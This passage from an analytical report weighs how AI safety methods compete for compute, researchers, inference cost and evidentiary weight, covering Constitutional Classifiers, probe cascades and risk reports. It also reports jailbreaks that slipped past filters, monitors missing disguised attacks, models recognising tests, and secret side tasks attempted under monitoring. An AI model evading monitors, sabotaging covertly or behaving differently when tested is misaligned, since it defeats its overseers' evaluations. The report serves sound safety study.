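| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 |
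| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 |

The two sources are equally good when customers' later share is 63.5%, which Gan calls the funding threshold. Extra safety compute should come from customers if their later share is above this threshold, and partly from capability research if it is below.

The threshold depends on the assumptions. If capability research starts with more than about 64% of compute, cutting it causes so little delay that it becomes the better source of compute, however much customers could use later. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes from this that the compute should come from capability research. Since the 73% also includes free users and internal use, research's share could be below the threshold.

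These risks come from a hypothetical scenario. Gan took the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk to 40%, a figure from the same example. If the initial risk were 25%, the best early use of customers' compute would reduce it to 14%. A real company therefore can't use the fall from 75% to 58% to estimate how many lives another chip would save, but the result does show how a modest cut in customers' services could free enough compute for a large proportional increase in safety research.

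Gan's model treats safety research as a single quantity. If $s$ nearly triples, preference optimisation for safety and interpretability can both grow, and nothing in the model favours one over the other. Whether safety work also advances capability could matter, though. When it doesn't, a regulator who has to fix the shares before knowing how well safety research works can, with the 11.5% limit, keep risk within 0.15 percentage points of what an informed regulator could achieve with the same kinds of plan. When it does, the gap can reach 5.9 points if customers can use the freed chips, because the regulator had room for more safety work than it chose. Preference optimisation probably advances capability more than circuit-level analysis does, so a single "safety share" may leave out an important difference between them.

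### Pledges and minimum shares

Companies and campaigners proposed devoting shares of resources to safety long before anyone could check them. The figures are not comparable because they are shares of different things.

| Figure | Safety's share | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023, over four years |
| Proposal by Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | At least a third | AI research and development budgets, with ethical use included |
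| AI Futures Project's proposal | About 5%, rising to about 25% | All of a company's compute |
| Anthropic's July 2026 estimate | 6% | Research and development compute in one week |

When OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much more capable than people, it pledged a fifth of the compute it had already secured to the work. The team's plans included better training signals and automated interpretability, so preference optimisation and interpretability both stood to gain. But the pledge didn't cover later purchases, and the company kept buying more compute. If a company reserves a fifth of its chips and then triples its total every year, the reserved chips make up 6.7% of the total after one year and 2.2% after two. OpenAI's spending on compute has grown at about that rate, according to one estimate (You).

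The team didn't last that long. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Citing people familiar with the team, *Fortune* reported that month that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to receiving 20%. By these accounts, the safety researchers' competitors for compute were the company's other projects.

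The AI Futures Project proposes that governments set how companies divide their compute. Its proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*, would require companies to use perhaps 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities. The safety minimum would start at about 5%, low enough that regulators could tolerate companies spending all of it on capabilities instead.

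The group expects regulators to find it very hard to tell safety research from capability research, since most projects will mix the two. It therefore proposes that, instead of judging this, regulators require companies to publish the results and nearly all the code from their safety compute. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then pay the full cost but share the benefits with its competitors. Even so, the group assumes in its projections that the 25% would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent on them directly.

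A publication rule could affect the two techniques differently. Researchers can study circuits in an older or open model and publish everything. Preference training of a production model uses methods and data that the company wants to keep secret, so the company would have a reason to exclude it from the safety minimum. The group concedes that too much transparency could make safety research less useful, because companies would keep their latest code out of it.

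### Researchers and opportunity cost

There is much less evidence about researcher time. The large developers don't publish how many of their researchers work on each technique. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety. This total probably leaves out many people who work on preference optimisation, because they belong to product or general training teams.

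Researchers are also less interchangeable than chips. Someone who has spent five years tracing circuits can't immediately take over a large reinforcement learning run, so competition for people is strongest when a company decides whom to hire or a student chooses a field.

The best-documented recent shifts in research effort took place within interpretability. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The team had found that sparse autoencoders were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent, and it decided to give research on them lower priority. That December, it moved further in the same direction by turning to more practical problems. A sparse autoencoder project at Google DeepMind in 2025 therefore competed most obviously with other interpretability projects.

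In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie argued that too high a proportion of junior researchers were choosing interpretability over other technical safety work. Ségerie reviewed the ways interpretability might reduce the risk from advanced AI and found most of them weak. For example, using it to audit models for deception seemed infeasible, and preventing deception seemed more workable.

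This is an argument about marginal value, so later successes don't settle it. Anthropic's use of interpretability in audits shows that interpretability research has produced something. Ségerie's critics would also need to show that the same people would have produced less elsewhere, and nobody has measured that.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, has since accepted part of the criticism. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argued that interpretability is unlikely to provide high confidence that a model is safe, but that no other method is likely to either, so it belongs in a portfolio of imperfect methods. This is a good reason to have some interpretability researchers, but it doesn't determine how many, and one could accept it and still agree with Ségerie that too many newcomers choose the field. Amodei, by contrast, urged other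 companies in 2025 to put more resources into interpretability.

Ségerie's essay also gives a reason to doubt that the supply of researchers is fixed. The best case for interpretability that Ségerie could find was that its puzzles attract talented people to AI safety. Suppose an interpretability programme recruits ten people, six of whom would otherwise have worked outside safety. The programme has taken four people from other safety work, but the field has gained six. If some of the six later move to preference optimisation, the programme may even have increased the number of people available for it.

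### When AI does part of the research

AI systems are making human time less scarce in some kinds of research. Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Park says Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work but does none of it fully autonomously.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic gave nine AI agents an open-ended alignment problem in April 2026. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. After a combined 800 hours and about \$18,000 of compute, they had closed 97% of the performance gap on the task. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents were not necessarily more productive per hour, since two people working a normal week put in about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents'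 total. But an agent's hour cost about \$23, and a company can start another nine agents in an afternoon.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, describes an August 2026 Anthropic project in which AI agents worked on ten known failures in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But people had already chosen the failures and worked out how to measure them, which is much of the difficulty when a model misbehaves in a new way.

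Cheaper research labour makes compute more valuable, because every new idea needs a test. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, in which progress in AI software depends on research labour $L$ and research compute $C$:

$$\text{progress} \propto L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

If AI agents quadrupled research labour while compute stayed the same, an extra unit of labour would be worth about half as much as before, and an extra unit of compute about twice as much. Nobody has shown that alignment research follows the formula behind these figures, but a shift in this direction is plausible. As agents take over more of the work, preference optimisation and interpretability should compete less for researchers and more for compute.

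Agents could also change the relative cost of the two techniques by making labour cheaper. In 2025 researchers still traced circuits by hand, while preference training of a large model needed many chips. Suppose labour makes up 80% of the cost of an interpretability project and 20% of the cost of a preference optimisation project. If the price of labour halves, interpretability becomes 40% cheaper and preference optimisation 10% cheaper. Whether interpretability's share of spending then rises or falls depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two.

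Human specialists can't easily change fields, which limits how much preference optimisation and interpretability compete for their time. AI agents could weaken that limit, because the same agent can tune a reward model and train probes on the same day. The agents in the August project combined the techniques, using steering to produce better training examples. If such agents become the main researchers, a developer could move research effort between the two fields almost as freely as it moves chips.

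People still have to check the results. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder, and safety research could reach the same point. If agents produce 20 promising results a week on preference optimisation and 20 on interpretability, but the only qualified reviewer can check ten in total, each interpretability result checked leaves time for one fewer on preference optimisation, however many chips the company buys.

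## Inference cost and latency as a shared budget

Developers use chips both for research and for inference, which means running finished models for users. Any protection that runs while a model is answering, such as a probe, uses some of the computing available for inference and may make the user wait longer. Preference optimisation happens almost entirely before release, so it competes with probes much less in inference than it does in research.

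### Paying once and paying for every token

A developer pays for preference training once per model, and the trained model then costs as much per token to run as an untrained one of the same size. A monitor costs something for every token it checks. If preference training costs $T$, serving the model costs $S$, and monitoring adds a fraction $m$ to the cost of serving, the combined bill for both protections is

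$$T + mS$$

Serving costs grow with use, so even a monitor with a small $m$ can cost far more than the training.

In practice the two kinds of cost overlap a little. Developers repeat preference training for each new model, and the training can change how much a model writes. If it trains a model to write 50 tokens about whether a request is safe before each 1,000-token answer, the total output becomes about 5% longer.

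Monitors also have one-off training costs. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on 2.1 billion tokens of conversation, and had to run all of them through the model to obtain the activations. Kramár and colleagues found that training a probe on very long prompts cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones, because the activations did not fit in the chips' memory. They avoided most of this expense by designing probes that can be trained on short prompts and still work on long ones.

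### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the costs of several versions of one runtime protection. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two filters that block a Claude model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both are language models that Anthropic fine-tuned on examples another model wrote to match a constitution listing permitted and forbidden content. One filter reads the user's prompt. The other scores the answer at every token, so users can start reading before the model has finished, and stops the answer if the score crosses a threshold.

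Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In automated tests on jailbreaks that Anthropic had kept out of the training data, the system refused more than 95% with the filters and 14% without them. The filters added 23.7% to the cost of inference and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. This rise was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, according to Anthropic's post *Constitutional classifiers*.

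The filters were expensive because a separate language model had to process text that Claude had already processed. They used no interpretability tools.

### Reusing the model's own computation

In a 2025 follow-up study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for monitors that need less compute. They compared separate classifiers with monitors that start from the activations of the model they protect. One of these monitors shares all but the last layer with the model and uses a copy of that layer retrained to recognise harmful prompts. The compute figures in the table are illustrative, since the real ones depend on confidential details of the model.

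| Monitor | Added computing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Large separate classifier | 25% | Best of the separate classifiers smaller than the model itself |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About as good as the large classifier |
| Medium separate classifier | 9% | Better than either probe |
| Probe using a running average | 0.1% | Between the small and medium classifiers |
| Small separate classifier | 2% | Slightly worse than the running-average probe |
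| Probe averaging the whole prompt | 0.1% | Worse than a classifier costing 0.6% |

The two probes in the table use the same amount of compute, but one detects much more than the other. Averaging over a whole prompt can hide a dangerous paragraph in a long document. The better probe keeps a running average that gives most weight to the latest tokens, and uses the highest value of that average.

The study covered only prompts, which make up most of the tokens a model processes. It also did not test the monitors against attackers trying to defeat them. Its results show that reused activations contain useful information, but not how well a probe works once people know it is there.

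### What a cascade costs

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also tested cascades, in which a cheap monitor screens everything and passes suspicious cases to an expensive one. The cost is

$$C = c_1 + f\,c_2$$

where $c_1$ is the cost of the screen, $c_2$ is what the expensive monitor would cost if it checked everything, and $f$ is the fraction of traffic that the screen passes on. With a probe at 0.1%, a classifier at 25% and 5% of traffic passed on, the overhead is $0.1 + 0.05 \times 25 = 1.35\%$, instead of 25% for the classifier alone.

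A cascade can save money but miss more harmful requests than two full layers. The expensive monitor checks only what the screen flags, so a harmful request gets through if either monitor misses it, whereas it gets through two full layers only if both do. If each monitor catches 95% of harmful requests and their failures are independent, two full layers stop 99.75% and a cascade stops about 90%. Developers can compensate by making the screen very sensitive, since its false alarms lead to a second check rather than a refusal. But the extra false alarms raise $f$ and therefore the cost.

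### Where the 40-fold saving came from

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* how Anthropic put these ideas into a production system. Some harmful answers look harmless without the prompt, so they first replaced the two filters with a single "exchange classifier" that reads prompt and answer together. This used 50% more compute than the 2025 design. They then built a cascade from a small classifier and a larger one, and finally replaced the small classifier with a probe.

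| System | Computing (2025 design = 100) | Serious breaches per million attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A serious breach is an attack that draws reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

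The paper reports that the final system costs about 40 times less than the exchange classifier, and the table gives $150/3.5 \approx 43$. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic and costs almost nothing. For a model with 27 billion parameters, it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. With $c_1$ close to zero, the formula gives a saving of

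$$\frac{c_2}{0.055\,c_2} \approx 18$$

Another factor of about 2.4 is missing, and it comes from a lower $c_2$. Anthropic built the new classifier on a more recent small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and made its software more efficient. On the table's scale, the last row implies an inference cost of $3.5/0.055 \approx 64$ for running the new classifier on all traffic, compared with 150 for the old one.

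We can check this figure against the cascade without a probe. Its small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic, so $27.8 = (\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1)\,c_2$, which again gives $c_2 \approx 64$. According to the paper's text, the new classifier gives a threefold saving, which would mean both cascades used somewhat less compute than the table reports.

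By the same arithmetic, screening accounted for about 77% of the cascade's cost before the probe was introduced. Removing that cost cut the total by a factor of 4.3, and passing on 5.5% of traffic instead of 10% cut it by a further factor of 1.8. Together these give the eightfold saving the paper reports between the two cascades.

The probe also improved detection. For each exchange the probe passes to the classifier, the system combines their scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. In tests on recorded jailbreaks, a probe combined with a classifier did better than two classifiers, even though the two classifiers used more compute. One likely reason is that the probe's scores were less correlated with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other.

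Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the added compute at about 1%. This agrees with the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is 0.8%.

The improvements in error rates are much less certain than the large fall in cost. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05%, from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But their own table gives the 2025 design a rate of 0.073%. On that comparison, refusals fell by only about a third, and both systems without a probe refused slightly less. Testers found one serious breach of the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous cascade's rate, the expected number would have been 1.7, so the apparent gain in safety over that cascade could easily be chance.

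### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind arrived at a similar design for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues compared probes with versions of Gemini prompted to act as monitors. They ranked the monitors by a weighted average of error rates, in which wrongly flagging an ordinary request counts ten times as much as missing an attack.

| Monitor | Weighted error | Ordinary short requests flagged | Short attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed |
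|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0% | 0.3% | 8.6% | 20.7% | 6.1% |
| Selected probe | 2.6% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 42.5% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.7% | 0.7% | 11.4% | 41.8% | 55.4% |
| Simple linear probe | 6.2% | 1.1% | 13.7% | 47.6% | 99.1% |

The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model monitor, and performed better overall than the cheapest one. Its main weakness was attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story. It missed twice as many of these as Flash did. The simple linear probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt, so a company that "uses probes" may still be poorly protected.

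In their cascade, the probe decides alone when its score is very high or very low, and Flash decides the cases in between. Error was lowest when Flash handled about 8% of requests, which by the cascade formula costs about a twelfth as much as using Flash for everything. The team also reports a cascade that beat Flash at around a fiftieth of its cost, which means sending Flash about 2% of requests, if those requests are of average length. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the savings are again clearer than the improvement in accuracy.

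OpenAI uses probes as the first of several checks on its own internal AI agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the later stages as a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response. With more than two stages, the cost becomes

$$C = c_1 + f_1 c_2 + f_1 f_2 c_3 + \dots$$

A probe that takes little compute therefore doesn't guarantee a system that does. In August, Constantin (2026) reported a figure close to the overhead of Anthropic's first filters, in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. If a reviewer takes as much compute to run as the agent it checks, reading a fifth of the agent's work would be enough to produce such an overhead. The cost in money also depends on what the 20% is added to, since 20% more compute for a company's internal agents could cost much less than 20% more for its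 whole service.

### How checks add delay

The cost of computing for a monitor is separate from the delay it adds. A company can buy more chips to run a slow monitor, but each user still has to wait if the answer can't continue until the monitor finishes.

*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes open-source software that runs probes either inline or asynchronously. An inline probe pauses the model while it checks the latest activations, and can stop the answer before the next token. An asynchronous probe checks a copy of the activations while the model keeps running, so it adds no delay but can only report what it finds. If it falls behind, the software discards the oldest activations in its queue by default.

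An inline probe adds roughly $k(t_c + t_p)$ to the time needed to generate each token, where $k$ is the number of activations the probe checks, $t_c$ is the time needed to copy one out of the model, and $t_p$ is the time the probe takes to score it. If the probe checks one activation per token and each check takes 1 millisecond, a 500-token answer takes half a second longer. An operator can set a time limit for the probe, but must then decide whether to continue or stop the answer when the probe exceeds it. Continuing risks missing something harmful, while stopping may cut off a harmless user.

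Serving software can add further delays. vLLM, a widely used system, processes many users' requests together, so a probe that makes one request wait can delay the whole batch. A command to stop generating also takes effect at least one token late. Such a gap can matter, as it did in tests of an early version of Anthropic's filters, when one participant seemed to have found a jailbreak that worked on nearly everything. Sharma and colleagues traced the result to a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had flagged the answer.

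One compromise is to let the model keep generating text but withhold that text until the probe has scored it. Alfano and colleagues measured the effect using a large model that ran on four chips and served 64 users at once.

| | No probe | Probe on the same four chips | Probe on a fifth chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in total output | – | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| Typical wait for the first token | 288 ms | 385 ms | – |

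The fifth chip nearly eliminates the loss of output but adds 25% more hardware, so output per chip falls by about 20% unless the extra chip can also do other work. A company could therefore report an overhead of 0.6% while paying for 25% more chips.

Copying the activations accounts for very little of this delay. In an experiment on a much smaller model, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) found that copying them caused no measurable delay with one request at a time, and a 0.067% delay with eight at once. Scoring the activations, scheduling that work and holding back the text caused far longer delays.

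In a cascade, the average delay can understate the delay for exchanges that need a second check. If 5.5% of exchanges need a second check that takes 400 milliseconds, the average delay rises by only 22 milliseconds, but about one exchange in 18 is delayed by the full 400.

Even a fast monitor may detect harmful material late. In tests by Alfano and colleagues, 2,828 conversations contained harmful material. Their probe raised its first alarm before or during the first harmful passage in 66% of them, afterwards in 28%, and never in 6%. A late alarm can still stop the rest of a long answer, but it helps less if an AI agent has already deleted someone's files.

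### The same protection at 96% or 50% of the bill

Suppose a company spends \$10 million on preference training and \$1 billion on serving its model. If monitoring adds 24% to the cost of serving, it costs \$240 million, or 96% of the \$250 million total for safety. If the company then finds a monitor that does the same job for 1%, monitoring costs \$10 million, or half of a \$20 million total. Because the company still monitors every conversation, this is the low-$\sigma$ case, in which a tool's share of spending falls when it becomes cheaper.

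The share also depends on how popular the model is.

| Cost of serving | Monitoring's share at 24% | Monitoring's share at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| \$10 million | 19% | 1% |
| \$100 million | 71% | 9% |
| \$1 billion | 96% | 50% |
| \$10 billion | 99.6% | 91% |

The company's safety methods stay the same from row to row within each column. A start-up and a large developer with the same training and monitor would report very different shares.

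Monitoring is also a different category from interpretability. Suppose the 24% monitor was a text filter and the 1% monitor is a cascade that starts with a probe. If the probe costs 0.1% of serving, as in the illustrative figures above, it costs \$1 million and the classifier behind it costs \$9 million. Interpretability's share of the safety bill then rises from zero to 5%, while monitoring's share falls from 96% to 50%. The classifier costs nine times as much as the probe, even though it runs on perhaps one conversation in 18 and the probe runs on all of them.

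### Probes mostly compete with other filters

In Anthropic's case, the probe replaced a small text classifier. The two competed directly, because both screened the same conversations and each would have used compute and time on every token. A probe can also make another filter more likely to be used. Running an expensive classifier on all traffic may cost too much, but a company might decide it can afford one if a probe leaves only 5% of traffic for it to check.

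Preference training has a weaker connection to inference cost. Better refusal training hardly reduces the cost of a monitor, which still has to process all traffic. Nearly all of that traffic is harmless, so the number of cases that reach the expensive classifier depends mostly on how often harmless requests look suspicious. A company would save money only if it trusted the training enough to monitor less.

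Cunningham, Peng and colleagues considered training the protection into the main model, which would have added almost nothing to the cost of each answer. They preferred a separate monitor for three reasons unrelated to inference cost: training could harm the model's other abilities, a fault would be harder to patch, and the training process was already complicated.

Preference training and monitoring still compete indirectly, because a company can move money and many of its chips between serving and research. Gan's calculation implies that Anthropic spent at most about \$2.4 billion on computing for paying customers in the first half of 2026. Monitoring all of that use would cost about \$570 million at an overhead of 23.7%, and \$24 million at 1%. The difference would pay for slightly more than six months of safety research, at the roughly \$19 million a week that Anthropic's July figures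 imply. Anthropic could spend such a saving on preference training, or equally on interpretability, a larger model or lower prices.

Preference training and monitors compete more directly over wrongful refusals. Users will tolerate only a limited number, whether training or a monitor causes them. Suppose a company will accept wrongful refusals in 0.6% of coding sessions. If its refusal training causes none, the company can use the more sensitive setting of Alfano and colleagues' probe, which flagged 0.56% of harmless coding sessions and, in a separate test, caught 93% of harmful passages. If the training causes wrongful refusals in 0.5% of sessions, the company has to use the less sensitive setting, which flagged only 0.09% of harmless sessions but caught only 65% of harmful passages.

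## Weight in a safety case

The last shared resource in the reply is the evidence that reviewers weigh before a release. Evidence does not run out as chips do, so behavioural tests and evidence from inside the model may not compete at all, even though a company that decides mainly on behavioural tests may seem to leave little room for the other kind.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in defence and nuclear power used such arguments long before AI companies did. According to Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, best practice is to divide the overall safety claim into a claim about each hazard, define what would count as adequately addressing that hazard, and then identify the evidence. For example, one hazard might be that a language model sabotages its developer's safety research.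 The developer could claim that the chance of this is below 1% and cite tests in which the model had an opportunity for sabotage but did not take it.

Passed tests support that claim only if they resemble real work and the testers would have recognised sabotage. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, count such assumptions as part of an argument, which combines them with evidence and reasoning to justify a certain level of confidence in a claim. They measure confidence as a probability and call the remainder doubt, so a reviewer who is 95% confident has 5% doubt. Because some doubt nearly always remains, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgement to stay part of safety cases.

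A useful measure of the weight of a tool's evidence is how far that evidence should move a reviewer's estimate of the risk. The number of claims that cite the tool is a less useful measure, because a company can cite it in every chapter without changing any reviewer's mind.

### An example in odds

Suppose reviewers think there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous flaw, which is odds of 1 to 9. When the model passes a test, they divide the odds by

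$$k = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{no flaw})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{flaw})}$$

If every safe model passes the behavioural tests and one flawed model in ten also passes, $k$ is 10. For an audit of the model's internals that finds nothing wrong, $k$ is 3 here. The table compares strong behavioural tests with weak ones, which half of all flawed models would pass.

| | Strong tests ($k=10$) | Weak tests ($k=2$) |
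|---|---|---|
| Risk before any evidence | 10% | 10% |
| Risk after passed tests | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Risk after tests and audit | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Reduction due to the audit | 0.7 points | 3.4 points |

The same audit lowers the probability of a flaw almost five times as much when the tests are weak as when they are strong. On this measure, the two kinds of evidence are Edgeworth substitutes, meaning that more of one makes the other less valuable, much as with independent layers of protection. The audit always divides the odds of a flaw by 3, so it lowers the log odds by the same amount in both columns.

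### Whether weight is scarce

The logarithms of the factors add. Strong tests contribute $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ and the audit $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$, so the tests have 68% of the weight. If researchers improve the audit until it divides the odds by 30, the tests' share falls to 40%, although the tests are as informative as before.

The two can still replace each other if the company stops collecting evidence once it is confident enough. Suppose it releases a model when the risk is below 1%. If the odds start at 1 to 9, it needs evidence that divides the odds by more than 11. Tests that divide them by 12 would be enough, and the company could skip the audit. With the weak tests, the risk is still 1.8% after the audit, so the company has to find more evidence or wait.

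Evaluators have limited time. METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to run its own tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, so its preliminary assessment of the model's ability to do AI research relied mainly on background from earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview.

Suppose an evaluator has ten days, and spending them all on behavioural testing would divide the odds by 10. Five days of testing would divide them by 6, since the most informative tests come first, and five days of auditing would divide them by 3. Splitting the time would therefore divide the odds by 18 and give the company a stronger case, with a risk of 0.6% compared with 1.1% for ten days of testing.

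Reviewers also need time to check the argument. METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, and asked the company more than two dozen questions. A chapter on a model's activations would add to this work, and fewer reviewers could judge it.

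### When two arguments share an assumption

Multiplying the factors is correct only if the audit is as informative after the tests as it would have been alone. Engineers have studied this problem in "multi-legged" arguments, where two or more lines of argument support the same claim. Bloomfield and Littlewood's *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* explains that the idea comes from building systems with different backup components.

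Littlewood and Wright analysed the claim that a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. Two kinds of evidence support the claim. The first is testing, in which engineers run the software thousands of times and find no failures, using an "oracle", a procedure for telling right outputs from wrong ones. The second is a proof that the software matches its specification. If the specification is wrong, the engineers have proved the wrong thing, and the oracle is more likely to be wrong too.

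In one of their examples, each leg alone left 12% doubt and the two together left 4.5%. The second leg was well worth having, but the remaining doubt was higher than the 1.4% that multiplying the two doubts would have given. The gain was much smaller with less optimistic figures. The proof alone left 12% doubt, testing alone left 7.4%, and both together left 6.2%.

The doubt left after both legs can depend heavily on whether the assumptions fail together. In another example, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong. The remaining doubt is about 0.02% if the oracle is right whenever the specification is wrong, but 9.8% if the oracle is wrong in all of those cases too.

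A successful check can even lower confidence in software. With one set of figures, successful testing raised confidence from 80% to 99.96%. A successful proof alone would have raised it to 96.6%, but adding the proof to the tests reduced it to 96.7%. A check can pass because the software is good or because the check is faulty, and in this case the proof raised the probability of a wrong specification from 0.04% to 3.7%. Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts would hold all the beliefs behind these figures, and they take no position on whether the effect occurs in practice.

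The same problem can affect tests and audits of an AI model. Suppose both assume that the researchers know roughly what a dangerous flaw would look like, and that there is a 10% chance they don't. If they are wrong, a flawed model passes everything. If they are right, the factors are 10 and 3 as before. A flawed model then passes both checks with probability

$$0.9 \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{3} + 0.1 = 0.13$$

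| Evidence | Odds divided by | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 5.3 | 2.1% |
| Audit alone | 2.5 | 4.3% |
| Both, multiplied as if independent | 13.2 | 0.8% |
| Both, allowing for the shared assumption | 7.7 | 1.4% |

More evidence of the same kind could never bring the risk below 1.1%, because all of it would rely on the same assumption. Halving the chance that the assumption is wrong would bring the risk down to 0.9% with no further tests or audits. A developer in this position might do better to spend the next week of research looking for kinds of flaw that nobody had considered.

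### What Anthropic's risk reports rest on

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals that it pursued consistently. Interpretability has a part in each of the argument's three claims.

| Claim | Evidence from training and behaviour | Evidence from interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Such goals were unlikely to begin with | Earlier models, the incentives in training, failed attempts to produce subtly misaligned models | "Limited" investigations of recent models |
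| The alignment assessment found no such goals | Simulated scenarios, monitoring of early use, outside testing | Investigations of the model's internals |
| The model could not have hidden them | Mistakes on complex tasks, tests of covert sabotage | Steering during tests, exploratory investigations |

Anthropic wrote that it did not yet understand its models' internal states well enough to assess a model definitively by studying it in isolation, so it looked for agreement between several kinds of evidence. Its sabotage risk report on the same model listed "exploratory" interpretability work sixth among the support for the third claim.

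Some of the behavioural evidence for that claim came from the model's failures. Opus 4.6 sometimes miscalculated dates or accidentally deleted files, which Anthropic took as indirect evidence that the model could not reliably hide a goal across many tests. When researchers asked the model to complete a secret side task while a monitor read its reasoning, it succeeded only 18% of the time. Both kinds of evidence become weaker as models become more capable.

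Unlike the other interpretability work, steering made the behavioural tests more informative. Anthropic's argument depended on behavioural tests, most of which it ran both with and without steering against test awareness. If awareness reduces the tests' factor from 10 to 2 and steering fully restores it, the risk after passed tests is 1.1% instead of 5.3%. This is a larger improvement than the audit achieved with weak tests in the odds example. Crediting it to either the tests or the steering alone would be arbitrary, since it required both.

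Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, makes eight claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that many of the later claims depend on this one. Anthropic has not seen certain kinds of severe misalignment, and it counts this as evidence that they are absent because a model would probably have been unable to hide them. In Littlewood and Wright's terms, several legs of the argument share one assumption. Anthropic acknowledges among the report's limitations that it could be wrong about covert capabilities.

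Models' behaviour has also changed Anthropic's overall risk ratings. In April 2026, Anthropic called the risk from Claude Mythos Preview very low, but higher than for previous models. In the September system card for Mythos 5.1, it raised its rating to low for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, Anthropic kept the same rating for Claude Opus 5.5 and referred readers to the August report. A newer model's safety case can thus rest on an older assumption, which the developer needs to recheck as capabilities grow.

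### How outside reviewers judged the evidence

METR and an internal Anthropic team reviewed the company's pilot sabotage report in 2025. According to Anthropic, both agreed with the report's assessment of the level of risk but questioned parts of its reasoning and evidence.

For Opus 4.6, the main dispute was over how much weight the behavioural tests deserved. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, received two early versions of the model, on 24 and 26 January 2026. It found no extreme misalignment. But the model wrote so often that it might be in a test that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments (*Where we are on evaluation awareness*; system card passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*). In its review of the sabotage report, METR also named test awareness as its primary concern about the alignment assessment. Anthropic thought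 the problem was manageable because it also had interpretability tools and observations of real use.

Zvi Mowshowitz broadly accepts the low rating in the August report but finds several of the report's arguments weak. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic did not notice until a later review that a model had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs. This weakens any argument that Anthropic would have noticed worse behaviour. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an external review of the report but had not.

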